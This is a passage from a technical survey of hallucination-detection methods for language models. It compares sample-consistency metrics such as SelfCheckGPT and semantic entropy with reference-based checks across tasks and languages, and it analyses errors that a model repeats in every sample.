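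| Task | AUC-PR, guessing | AUC-PR, pairwise | AUC-PR, reference-based | Share of possible gain, pairwise | Share of possible gain, reference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find factual sentences | 0.108 | 0.403 | 0.653 | 33% | 61% |
| Find non-factual sentences | 0.829 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 47% | 71% |
| Find factual single claims | 0.521 | 0.607 | 0.680 | 18% | 33% |
| Find non-factual single claims | 0.436 | 0.575 | 0.637 | 25% | 36% |

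Guessing already scores 0.829 on non-factual sentences, so the pairwise score of 0.909 is a gain of 0.080, while the reference-based score of 0.950 is a gain of 0.121. Across the four rows, the pairwise gain was between 54% and 69% of the reference-based gain. The pairwise score also correlated less strongly with the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, at 0.31 against 0.49 for sentences and 0.23 against 0.35 for single claims.

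Both metrics did worse on single claims. A sentence with five facts, three of them unsupported, gives the comparator three chances to find a problem, while a single claim gives it only one. Kang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which NLI models failed on surprisingly simple sentences.

Other pairwise scores were much weaker than ENT. The contradiction score, CON, had a correlation of 0.11 with the human labels and was slightly worse than guessing at finding non-factual sentences (0.804). The article contradicted only 15% of the facts, so most of the unsupported content contained little for a contradiction score to detect. Pairwise ROUGE-1 precision was also worse than guessing at finding non-factual sentences. Kang and colleagues conclude that pairwise metrics always do worse than reference-based ones. The few exceptions in their results are small and involve scores that barely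 worked in either setting.

Kang and colleagues also tested mFACT, a classifier trained on automatically labeled and translated hallucination data. On these texts, pairwise ENT, an untrained comparison of samples, was better than mFACT at finding factual sentences (0.403 against 0.357) and about equally good at finding non-factual ones.

Unverifiable content was harder to find. The UNV score did slightly better than mFACT on sentences and slightly worse on single claims, where it barely beat guessing. Kang and colleagues don't give separate pairwise results for this task, and a pairwise version would measure something different. A high pairwise UNV means that the other samples neither support nor contradict a claim, which doesn't show whether Wikipedia covers the subject.

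These numbers are rough for several reasons. Only about a dozen of the 111 sentences were fully supported, so a few changed labels could shift the results for factual sentences considerably. The guessing levels for the two classes should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.94 for sentences and 0.96 for claims. The claim-level guessing values are also hard to reconcile with the labels, because Wikipedia supported only 29% of the single claims, not 52%. They would make more sense if the calculation had left out the unverifiable claims. The reference-based correlation for sentences was only 0.31 in English alone, so the combined value of 0.49 depends heavily on the Chinese texts.

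The evaluation also favored the reference-based metric because the annotators judged the texts by the same Wikipedia articles that this metric used. They labeled a sentence non-factual if it made a true claim that the article omits, like the cello in the Valsted biography. The reference-based metric also gives such a sentence a low score, which matches the label. If the other samples include the claim, the pairwise metric gives the sentence a high score, which counts as a mistake. Since half of all facts were unverifiable, this could account for part of the gap.

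### Why agreement between two metrics is weaker evidence

Hand labeling is slow, so Kang and colleagues also tested how well the pairwise and reference-based scores agree. In English, the two versions of ENT had a correlation of 0.55. This is higher than either version's correlation with the human labels (0.31 and 0.49), which is a reason to be suspicious of the agreement between them.

Both scores use the same NLI model to compare texts. If that model tends to give long sentences low entailment probabilities whatever the premise, a biography with long sentences will score low against both Wikipedia and the samples. The two metrics will then agree even if every word of the biography is true.

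A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let the pairwise score be $P = a + e$ and the reference-based score be $R = b + e$. Here $a$ depends on the samples, $b$ depends on the article, and $e$ is the comparator's error for that text, which is the same in both. Assume that $a$, $b$ and $e$ are uncorrelated and that $a$ and $b$ have equal variance. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

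If the error varies as much as $a$ and $b$ do, $r$ is 0.5. The two metrics would then appear to agree fairly well, even though the samples carry no information about the article's content.

If the two scores had nothing in common except what they share with the human labels, their correlation would be about 0.31 × 0.49, or 0.15, but the observed value was 0.55. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of texts and noise in the labels would lower the expected value. It still suggests that much of the agreement between the scores has little to do with whether the claims are supported.

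This is less of a problem for agreement with human labels. A person reading the article is unlikely to make the same mistakes as an NLI model, so the comparator's errors usually lower the correlation with the labels.

### Newer models and more tasks

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, with full results for four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. None of the methods checks a response against a source document, so the benchmark can't show which kind of metric is better. It does show how far the results for pairwise metrics hold for newer models and for tasks other than biographies.

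Each model answered every question once and then produced five more samples at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini labeled the first answer as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers, and the evaluation excluded refusals. The table gives the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's NLI version, which scores each response by the sentence with the highest average contradiction probability.

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
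|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.663 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.671 |
| Answers from retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 0.606 | 0.713 | 0.679 | 0.700 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 0.700 | 0.644 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.826 | 0.833 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| Problems that require a theorem (TheoremQA) | 0.558 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.505 |
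| Average of all 17 datasets | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.625 | 0.622 |

Trivia questions gave the best results in the table for all four models. These questions are close to what SelfCheckGPT was designed for, because each answer is a short fact that the model either recalls or has to guess. The results for summaries were mediocre. Every summary came with a source document, but a pairwise metric doesn't use it. On TheoremQA, the NLI version was close to guessing for every model, while the BERTScore version did better, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.74.

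The two Qwen models had a lower average than the two Llama models, so a result for one family may not hold for another. Using a larger model didn't consistently help either. Li and colleagues also ran part of the benchmark on Llama 3.3 70B, where the NLI version's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.720, compared with 0.920 for the 8B model.

SelfCheckGPT compared less favorably with token probabilities than it had on GPT-3. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own tokens were, needs only the original response. It had a higher average AUROC than both versions of SelfCheckGPT on three of the four models. In a timing test on Llama 3.2 3B, processing up to 100 examples took 4.5 seconds with perplexity and 441 seconds with the NLI version, which spent nearly all of that time generating samples. However, Li and colleagues didn't include the version that prompts a language model, which had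 performed best on the GPT-3 passages.

Even the weak results may be slightly overstated. The tables contain more than a thousand AUROCs, and none is below 0.5, although some poor detectors should fall below that level by chance. Li and colleagues write that they applied a common rule for the direction of scores. If that rule reversed the scores of detectors with AUROCs below 0.5, a value such as 0.526 could come from a detector that tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

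### A comparison in which the samples did better

Cherif also tested reference-based methods on the 600 answers used for the all-pairs agreement score, and the pairwise score did better. The four small models had each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The pairwise score had an AUROC of 0.638. An NLI model that compared claims with evidence had 0.584, and a method that checked claims against passages retrieved from outside sources had 0.454, which is worse than guessing.

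These pooled figures are hard to interpret because the datasets differed so much in difficulty. The models answered 93% of questions wrong in TruthfulQA, 74% in Natural Questions and 2.5% in ARC. A detector that scored answers only by their dataset, high for TruthfulQA, medium for Natural Questions and low for ARC, couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any dataset. Its pooled AUROC would still be 0.91, far above that of any method in the study.

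Results for single datasets avoid this problem but rest on small numbers. Sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.93 on ARC, where there were only 5 wrong answers, and 0.68 on TruthfulQA, where there were only 14 right ones. Natural Questions is the most informative of the three because it had 148 wrong answers and 52 right ones. Sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.64 there, and the NLI model had 0.41.

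An AUROC of 0.41 means that right answers tended to look less well supported than wrong ones, which suggests a fault in the evidence or the comparator. The retrieval method had a more obvious fault, since it gave nearly every answer a hallucination score of about 0.94, meaning it found almost no support for anything, true or false. Cherif's results show that a reference-based metric can fail completely when it doesn't find usable evidence. They are weak evidence against checking a text with a good source document, as Manakul and colleagues and Kang and colleagues did.

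### From biographies to competition mathematics

In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) first went back to the GPT-3 passages and tried newer language models as comparators, still using only the samples. GPT-4o raised the AUC-PR for accurate sentences from ChatGPT's 0.671 to 0.741, slightly above the 0.731 that the prompted comparator had reached with Wikipedia in 2023. The passage correlation barely changed, however. It was 0.783 with ChatGPT, 0.775 with GPT-4o and 0.785 with the best alternative, Llama 3.1 8B with step-by-step reasoning. The prompted comparator with Wikipedia had reached 0.859. The samples themselves seem to limit how far better comparators can raise this correlation.

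The second dataset has 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem, and Muhammed and colleagues picked one at random for evaluation. GPT-3.5 first compared the chosen solution's final answer with the official one, and human annotators then checked each chosen solution. They labeled 137 as accurate, 38 as having the right answer but minor errors in the reasoning, and 823 as wrong. Guessing therefore gives an AUC-PR of 0.863 for flawed solutions and 0.137 for accurate ones.

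The next table converts the results into shares of the possible gain. All of the comparators used samples only.

| Comparator | Biographies: inaccurate sentences | Biographies: accurate sentences | Mathematics: flawed solutions | Mathematics: accurate solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word frequencies | 47% | 43% | −4% | 1% |
| NLI model | 72% | 54% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 76% | 55% | 68% | 50% |
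| GPT-4o, prompted | 78% | 65% | 56% | 12% |

The NLI model's correlation with the human labels fell from 0.741 on biographies to 0.053 on mathematics. Part of that drop comes from averaging the biography results over about eight sentences per passage, which reduces noise and usually raises a correlation. Each mathematical solution has only a single label. The shares in the table don't depend on passage averages, and they also show that the NLI model was close to useless on the mathematical problems.

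Muhammed and colleagues describe the results as an asymmetry, in which the methods detect flawed solutions well but fail to recognize accurate ones. The NLI model's AUC-PR was 0.876 for flawed solutions and 0.175 for accurate ones, but most of that difference arises because flawed solutions were six times as common, so guessing would also score higher on them. Measured against guessing, the NLI model was poor at both tasks. GPT-4o shows a more genuine asymmetry, with 56% of the possible gain over guessing for flawed solutions and 12% for accurate ones.

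GPT-3.5 was the exception, losing little of its advantage over guessing, although its correlation with the labels fell from 0.783 to 0.301. It isn't clear why it did so much better than GPT-4o, a stronger model. GPT-3.5 was used in the first round of answer matching, which may have helped it slightly, but people checked all the labels afterwards.

Long solutions are difficult to compare as texts. Muhammed and colleagues point out that a wrong solution may look similar to a right one because only the last step differs, and that two correct solutions may have little wording in common because they take different routes to the same answer. More training on ordinary NLI data didn't solve this. Mistral 7B then had a correlation of 0.756 on the biographies but only 0.201 on the mathematics, and its gain over guessing for accurate solutions was just 4%.

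The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT had AUROCs of about 0.83 for the Llama models on GSM8K, where the problems are much easier and the solutions shorter, so the fact that AIME is also math doesn't alone explain the failure there. Comparing whole solutions may be the wrong approach for AIME. Every answer in the competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program could extract the final number from each sample and count how many agree.

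## Results in languages with little training data

The human labels behind the biography results cover only English and Chinese. Researchers call most other languages low-resource because they have far less text in encyclopedias and in training data. A pairwise metric seems well suited to these languages because it doesn't need an encyclopedia article.

Output in such languages also seems to need more checking. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) trained classifiers to mark hallucinated tokens in 30 European languages and evaluated five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Hallucination rates were consistently higher in the lower-resource languages. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did worst in Icelandic, where up to 60% of its answers contained at least one hallucination. The classifiers may be less accurate in Icelandic, which could explain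 part of the difference.

A pairwise metric needs a model that can generate several full answers in the language and a comparator that can process them. If the samples are empty or in English, there is nothing useful to compare. If the NLI model performs poorly in the language, its scores are mostly noise.

### Agreement across 19 languages

Kang and colleagues translated their biography prompt into the other 18 languages with Google Translate and discarded outputs in the wrong language. They then measured how well the pairwise ENT score agreed with the reference-based one. The table shows ten of the languages. The token averages still include empty outputs and outputs in the wrong language.

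| Language | Correlation | Average tokens | Usable outputs | NLI model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.56 | 115.8 | Over 1,000 | Yes |
| English | 0.55 | 78.3 | Over 1,000 | Yes |
| German | 0.50 | 63.3 | Under 100 | Yes |
| Spanish | 0.46 | 62.8 | Over 1,000 | Yes |
| Thai | 0.36 | 14.8 | Over 1,000 | Yes |
| Vietnamese | 0.35 | 45.6 | Over 1,000 | Yes |
| Indonesian | 0.28 | 46.3 | Over 1,000 | No |
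| Ukrainian | 0.23 | 5.7 | Under 1,000 | No |
| Finnish | 0.09 | 1.7 | Under 100 | No |
| Korean | 0.05 | 2.0 | Under 1,000 | No |

Kang and colleagues conclude that pairwise metrics are effective only in higher-resource languages. The overall trend fits this conclusion, but their resource labels are rough. They class Thai as low-resource and Vietnamese as high-resource, yet the two have almost the same correlation. They also class Russian and Korean as low-resource, so the grouping probably reflects how well BLOOMZ-mt handles a language more than how much text exists in it.

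For unverifiable content, the pairwise and reference-based UNV scores correlated weakly even in the best languages, at 0.15 to 0.21 in English, French, Chinese and Spanish.

### Did the metric fail, or the generator?

BLOOMZ-mt often produced almost no text. Only 35% of its Ukrainian outputs contained text in a detectable language. If the other 65% were empty, the outputs with text averaged about 16 tokens, or one short sentence. Two such sentences about the same person may cover different facts and so get a low pairwise score even if both are true.

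The problem in German was that most of the outputs with a detectable language were in English, and only 2.8% were in German. With 500 people and five biographies each, that leaves about 70 usable outputs. Even if all 70 were independent, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.66. A pairwise metric also needs at least two German biographies of the same person. If the 70 were spread at random among the 500 people, only about seven of them could be compared with another German biography of the same person.

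The published German averages are also inconsistent. ENT averages 0.50 and DIFF averages −0.65. Since DIFF is ENT minus CON, the average contradiction probability (CON) would have to be 1.15, but a probability can't exceed 1. Either the two averages come from different sets of outputs, or one of them is wrong.

The low correlations are just as imprecise. By the same calculation, Finnish had about 84 usable outputs, and its interval runs from −0.13 to 0.30. The true Finnish correlation could be as high as the Indonesian one.

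Empty outputs can also be counted as hallucinations. The reference-based UNV score averaged 0.19 in English, 0.66 in Ukrainian, 0.91 in Finnish and 0.94 in Korean. The share of outputs with no detectable language was nearly as high as the score in Ukrainian (0.65), Finnish (0.90) and Korean (0.92). The averages probably count every empty output as completely unverifiable, so in these languages they mainly show how often the model failed to write anything. Kang and colleagues note that UNV may reflect generation errors other than hallucination.

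The comparator also seems to matter. Kang and colleagues trained their NLI model on the nine of their 19 languages that appear in XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset. The average correlations below cover all 19 languages, grouped by whether the model was trained on them and by the number of usable outputs.

| Usable outputs | NLI model trained on the language | NLI model not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
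| Over 1,000 | 0.47 (6 languages) | 0.28 (Indonesian only) |
| Under 1,000 | 0.36 (3 languages) | 0.17 (9 languages) |

The correlation is about 0.19 lower without NLI training in both rows, and about 0.11 lower with fewer outputs in both columns. This suggests that a weak comparator accounts for at least as much of the decline as a weak generator does. The evidence is rough because one cell contains a single language and several of the correlations come from very few outputs.

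The other 17 languages have no human labels, so a low correlation doesn't show which metric failed. One score could be wrong, or both could be, since they share an NLI model. A cleaner test would be to translate one set of labeled biographies into every language and score the translations. The generator would be the same for every language, so any decline would come from the metric or the translation.

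### Detection in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) evaluated detectors against correct answers instead of against another metric. They tested four Mistral and Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three sets, of about 2,500 questions each, asked for capitals, countries and official languages. Two more sets, which had no Urdu version, contained multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities. They prompted the models to answer in the language of the question, which should have reduced the problem of answers in the wrong language.

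Two of the detectors, SelfCheckGPT's word-frequency version and semantic entropy, use only samples, 20 per question. Semantic entropy here groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings. Another detector is a small neural network trained to recognize wrong answers from the model's internal state as it writes the first token. The table gives averages over the four models for the questions about capitals.

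| Measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC, trained detector | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that accuracy often falls several times as much as detection performance. They divide the drop in accuracy by the drop in AUROC, both in points out of 100. For semantic entropy in Hindi, accuracy drops 45 points and AUROC drops 12, a ratio of 3.75.

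This ratio is misleading because accuracy on open questions can fall to nearly zero, while a detector that guesses at random still has an AUROC of 0.5. From English to Hindi, accuracy fell by 58%. Semantic entropy's advantage over guessing fell by almost the same proportion, 57% (from 0.21 to 0.09). The advantage fell by 38% for SelfCheckGPT and 28% for the trained detector, both smaller declines than the one in accuracy.

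Results varied by task. On the official-languages task, semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 in all five languages, even though accuracy fell from 81% in English to 31% in Bengali. On the science questions, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC fell from 0.59 in English to 0.54 in Hindi and Bengali, which is close to guessing.

Errors in the labels probably exaggerate the decline somewhat. The program counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, and names can have several spellings in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. When the researchers checked 50 answers about capitals in each language, they found that the program had labeled 90% of the English answers correctly, but only 80% to 82% of those in the other languages. Most of the mistakes were correct answers marked wrong. Variant spellings also raise SelfCheckGPT's word-frequency score for correct answers.

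The SelfCheckGPT results also vary more than Datta and colleagues report. They write that changing the number of samples barely affected the AUROC, with standard errors below 0.01, but their table gives a standard error of 0.14 for Mistral 7B on the English questions about capitals. The average AUROC there is 0.58, compared with 0.71 in the main results. Semantic entropy was much more stable, so its figures are more trustworthy.

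The trained detector gets better results, but it is little help to someone without reference answers because it was trained on about 2,000 labeled answers per question set in each language. When one version was trained only on English answers, its average AUROC on capitals fell to 0.54 in Hindi and 0.52 in Urdu. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss, but that also requires labels in each language.

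Scarce training data still affects detectors that read a model's internal state. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tested another trained detector in English, French, Bengali and Amharic. With Mistral 7B, the detector scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on the HaluEval benchmark. Amharic, which is rare in the model's training data, was the hardest of the four languages.

A detector that works equally well in two languages can still leave a much larger share of wrong answers among the unflagged ones in the language where the model is less accurate. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong answers and flags 30% of right ones in both English and Urdu. In English, where 77% of answers are correct, about 11% of the unflagged answers are wrong, compared with about 55% in Urdu, where 26% of answers are correct.

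The 2026 study partly supports Kang and colleagues' conclusion. Detection from samples was usually worse in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English, but the signal rarely disappeared when models gave short answers in the right language. The study doesn't test their concern about weak NLI models, since neither of its sampling methods used one.

### Samples and evidence in 14 languages

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, tested both approaches on the same answers. Teams had to mark the hallucinated parts of answers by various models in 14 languages, from English and Chinese to Basque and Farsi. The main measure was intersection over union (IoU). If $P$ is the set of characters a system marks and $G$ the set that people marked, then

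$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Suppose people mark only "Oslo" as hallucinated in "Valsted died in Oslo". A system that marks "in Oslo" gets 4/7, or 0.57, and one that marks the whole sentence gets 4/20, or 0.20. Marking everything is a useful baseline because it scores well when the hallucinated parts are long.

Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used only samples. They compared short stretches of the original answer with 20 new answers per question from a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Their average IoU over the 14 languages was 0.37, against 0.34 for a baseline that marks the whole answer as hallucinated. They beat that baseline in 11 languages but lost to it in Finnish, Swedish and Chinese.

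These results don't show a clear disadvantage for low-resource languages. The gain over marking everything was 0.11 in Farsi and 0.05 in Basque, but only 0.02 in English. The system was weak in nearly every language, and its design may be part of the reason. It sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which produces very similar samples, and it drew them from a different model than the one that wrote the answer.

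The closest comparison is *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (López-Ponce, Salas-Jimenez et al., 2025), which used the same Llama model but gave it Wikipedia summaries. The model wrote a new answer from the summaries, and a program marked names, numbers and other key words in the original answer that didn't match the new one. The team entered the task only in English and Spanish.

| Method | IoU, English | IoU, Spanish |
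|---|---|---|
| Marking everything | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Llama samples | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama with Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Scores were clearly higher with Wikipedia evidence in both languages, but the methods also differed in how they chose which words to mark. The sampling system's English score is also uncertain. Vemula and Krishnamurthy give 0.366 in their table but 0.347 in their text, and the lower figure would put the system just below the score for marking everything.

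Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, modified SelfCheckGPT to use outside evidence, partly because comparing samples can miss an error that the model repeats. The version with the highest average IoU searched the web, gave GPT-4o the full pages and asked it five times which words were hallucinated. They report an average of 0.53 over the 14 languages, much higher than the 0.37 from samples alone. However, the samples-only system used Llama 3.2 3B, a far weaker model than GPT-4o, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the evidence. In Arabic, their GPT-4o systems with web search did much better than their Claude system, while some of their other GPT-4o systems did only slightly better.

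Other strong teams reached different conclusions about what mattered. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system that ranked first or second in 11 languages, and the paper calls retrieving relevant context crucial. The system in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) came first in Arabic and Basque. It used one language model to mark the errors and three others to vote on the marks. Capable judge models may therefore matter as much as retrieved documents in some lower-resource languages.

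Relevant documents are also harder to find outside English. López-Ponce and colleagues retrieved relevant Wikipedia pages for 120 of 154 English questions but only 84 of 152 Spanish ones. They describe their system as nearly twice as good in English, but marking all text as hallucinated also scored nearly twice as high there, so much of the difference comes from the test data. Spanish Wikipedia has about two million articles, so retrieval will probably fail more often in languages with smaller Wikipedias, such as Basque.

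## Errors that a model repeats in every sample

The main weakness of pairwise metrics is that samples can agree on a false answer. In the Valsted biography, all five samples give the same false opening date, 1931 (claim C). A better comparator wouldn't catch this error, because the samples do agree.

### Confabulations and consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors, which may come from misconceptions in the training data, training that rewards false answers, or systematic failures of reasoning. They write that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model's outputs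 are systematically bad.

Whether an error appears in every sample depends partly on chance. An error that a model makes 95% of the time will appear in all ten samples in about 60% of runs ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). In the other 40%, at least one sample will differ and the metric will show some disagreement.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to Farquhar and colleagues, even though Yarin Gal also worked on semantic entropy. They apply it to confident errors that persist through every rewording of the question and every change of instructions or sampling settings. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A wrong answer about sotorasib would therefore be a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues and a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues. The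 newer definition of confabulation covers repeated errors like claim C, but also questions on which a model gives a different wrong answer each time.

### A limit on the AUROC

Suppose that a share $c$ of wrong answers gets the lowest possible disagreement score. For semantic entropy, these are the questions where all the samples fall into one group. In the AUROC, a tie between a wrong answer and a right one counts as half. A wrong answer with the lowest score can't look more suspect than any right answer, so the best it can do is tie. The remaining wrong answers can at best look more suspect than every right answer. Therefore

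$$\text{AUROC} \le c \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-c) \cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

This calculation is new, not taken from the studies in this section, and uses only the definition of AUROC. If $c$ is 0.39, the AUROC can't exceed 0.805. If $c$ is 0.99, it can't exceed 0.505, which is barely better than guessing.

A detector reaches the limit only if every right answer also gets the lowest score. Right answers usually vary a little between samples, for instance in how precise they are. If only a share $r$ of right answers gets the lowest score, the limit falls to $1 - c(1 - r/2)$, which is 0.77 when $c$ is 0.39 and $r$ is 0.8.

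The same bound implies that $c$ is at most $2(1-A)$ when the AUROC is $A$, so a published AUROC limits the share of errors that could have had no disagreement. Drawing more samples can lower $c$ only if the model occasionally gives a different answer.

### Testing repeated errors separately

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on repeated errors and on other errors. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science set SciQ. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 samples and counted the error as repeated if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They made one test set in which every error was repeated and another in which none was, with the same number of errors in each. The table averages their AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

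| Method | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy was among the best methods for errors that varied but worse than guessing for repeated errors. The bound predicts this, because $c$ is 1 and the limit is 0.5 when every wrong answer has the lowest score. Six of the eight results were below 0.5, presumably because some right answers varied. The other two were 0.52 and 0.54, which is possible if the entropy differs slightly between repeated errors, for example because it was computed from a fresh set of samples.

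The other methods also did worse on repeated errors, but they kept more of their advantage over guessing. The classifier did best, though it needs labeled answers and the model's internal state, which users of commercial models can't access.

Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, they would probably have found fewer repeated errors, because some would have varied between samples. The detectors would presumably have been just as weak on the errors that still repeated.

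### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

It would be natural to assume that a model repeats an error because it has learned a falsehood. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, show that this isn't always the reason. They worked with Mistral, Llama and Gemma models and questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, in three steps:

1. Keep only the questions that the model answers correctly every time, both with its most probable answer and with random samples.
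2. Put the same questions in a different setting. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student named Bob, who only needs to pass a test, answers questions from another student, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. Keep the questions that the model now gets wrong, and measure how certain it is of the wrong answer.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, setting and measure.

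Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was about as certain of its wrong answers as the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more certain.

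The confident errors also overlapped between the two settings more than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, Simhi and colleagues took the errors with a high token probability in each setting and divided the number that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The result was 27%, compared with 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. When they measured confidence by semantic entropy instead, the figures were 17% and 2.7%.

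These percentages don't show how often confident errors occur in ordinary use, because Simhi and colleagues chose prompts that produce errors and left out every question the model couldn't answer in the first place. The percentages also can't replace $c$ in the bound, because an answer can pass a threshold for certainty without having the lowest possible disagreement score.

The follow-up study, *HACK*, sorts errors into four types by whether the model can produce the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. Confident errors on questions the model could answer made up 9% to 43%, close to the earlier range. *HACK* also tested whether the division by knowledge is real by adjusting the models' internal activations to steer them toward correct answers. This fixed up to 22% of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, but less than 8% of errors on the rest.

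The cause of a repeated error doesn't affect a pairwise metric as long as all the samples come from the same prompt. The cause does affect what to do next, because rewording the question may recover the right answer in one case but probably won't in the other.

### Scores that follow consistency

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, examined whether detection scores are more closely related to correctness or to consistency. They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions and varied each prompt, for example by shuffling the answer options. If $G(p(x))$ is the option a model picks for question $x$ under prompt version $p$, the self-consistency of the question is

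$$SC_x = P\big[\,G(p_i(x)) = G(p_j(x))\,\big]$$

for two randomly chosen versions $p_i$ and $p_j$. They called an answer consistent if this probability was at least 0.8.

One medical question describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed. The instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark counts both as the same mistake, but only the first produces the disagreement that a pairwise metric relies on.

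Ganesh and colleagues computed four detection scores, including an adaptation of SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they compared the average score of right answers with that of wrong ones, and the average score of consistent answers with that of inconsistent ones. They then tested whether each difference had the same direction across the 16 models. Three datasets and four scores gave 12 tests for consistency and 12 for correctness. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 11 of the consistency tests and 6 of the correctness tests.

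Ganesh and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that detection techniques detect consistency and not correctness. Correctness made a significant difference in half of the tests. On Wiki-FACTOR, a set of Wikipedia-based questions, the SelfCheckGPT adaptation had a smaller p-value for correctness (0.001) than for consistency (0.058). A p-value doesn't measure how well a score separates individual answers, and Ganesh and colleagues note that averaging the scores may hide some of their predictive power. All four detectors are simple baselines, and none of the tasks involves writing free text.

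On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, most errors were consistent across samples, and none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers. On the medical questions, errors were much more random, and three of the four scores differed significantly. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that SelfCheckGPT did much worse on TruthfulQA than on trivia. Pairwise metrics are therefore likely to work less well on topics with popular myths.

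Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged answers that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", more often than confident errors. Readers can already see the doubt in such answers, so a benchmark that counts them as hallucinations makes a detector look more useful than it is.

### When every sample falls into one group

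Pawar and colleagues measured how often a model's samples all fall into one group when its answer is wrong, which makes semantic entropy zero. The share of such errors ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on their financial summaries. These are the two values of $c$ used above, so even a perfect ranking of the remaining errors would give an AUROC of at most 0.805 on AmbigQA and 0.505 on the summaries.

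Pawar and colleagues don't name the model next to this range, but other details point to GPT-4.1 mini, their main test model, rather than GPT-5.4, on which standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. Among the questions with one group, a score based on token probabilities was typically higher for wrong answers on every dataset except SQuAD. On SQuAD, that score was worse than guessing for GPT-4.1 mini, with an AUROC of 0.45, but it reached 0.75 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC for semantic entropy on the summaries was 0.504, almost exactly at the limit.

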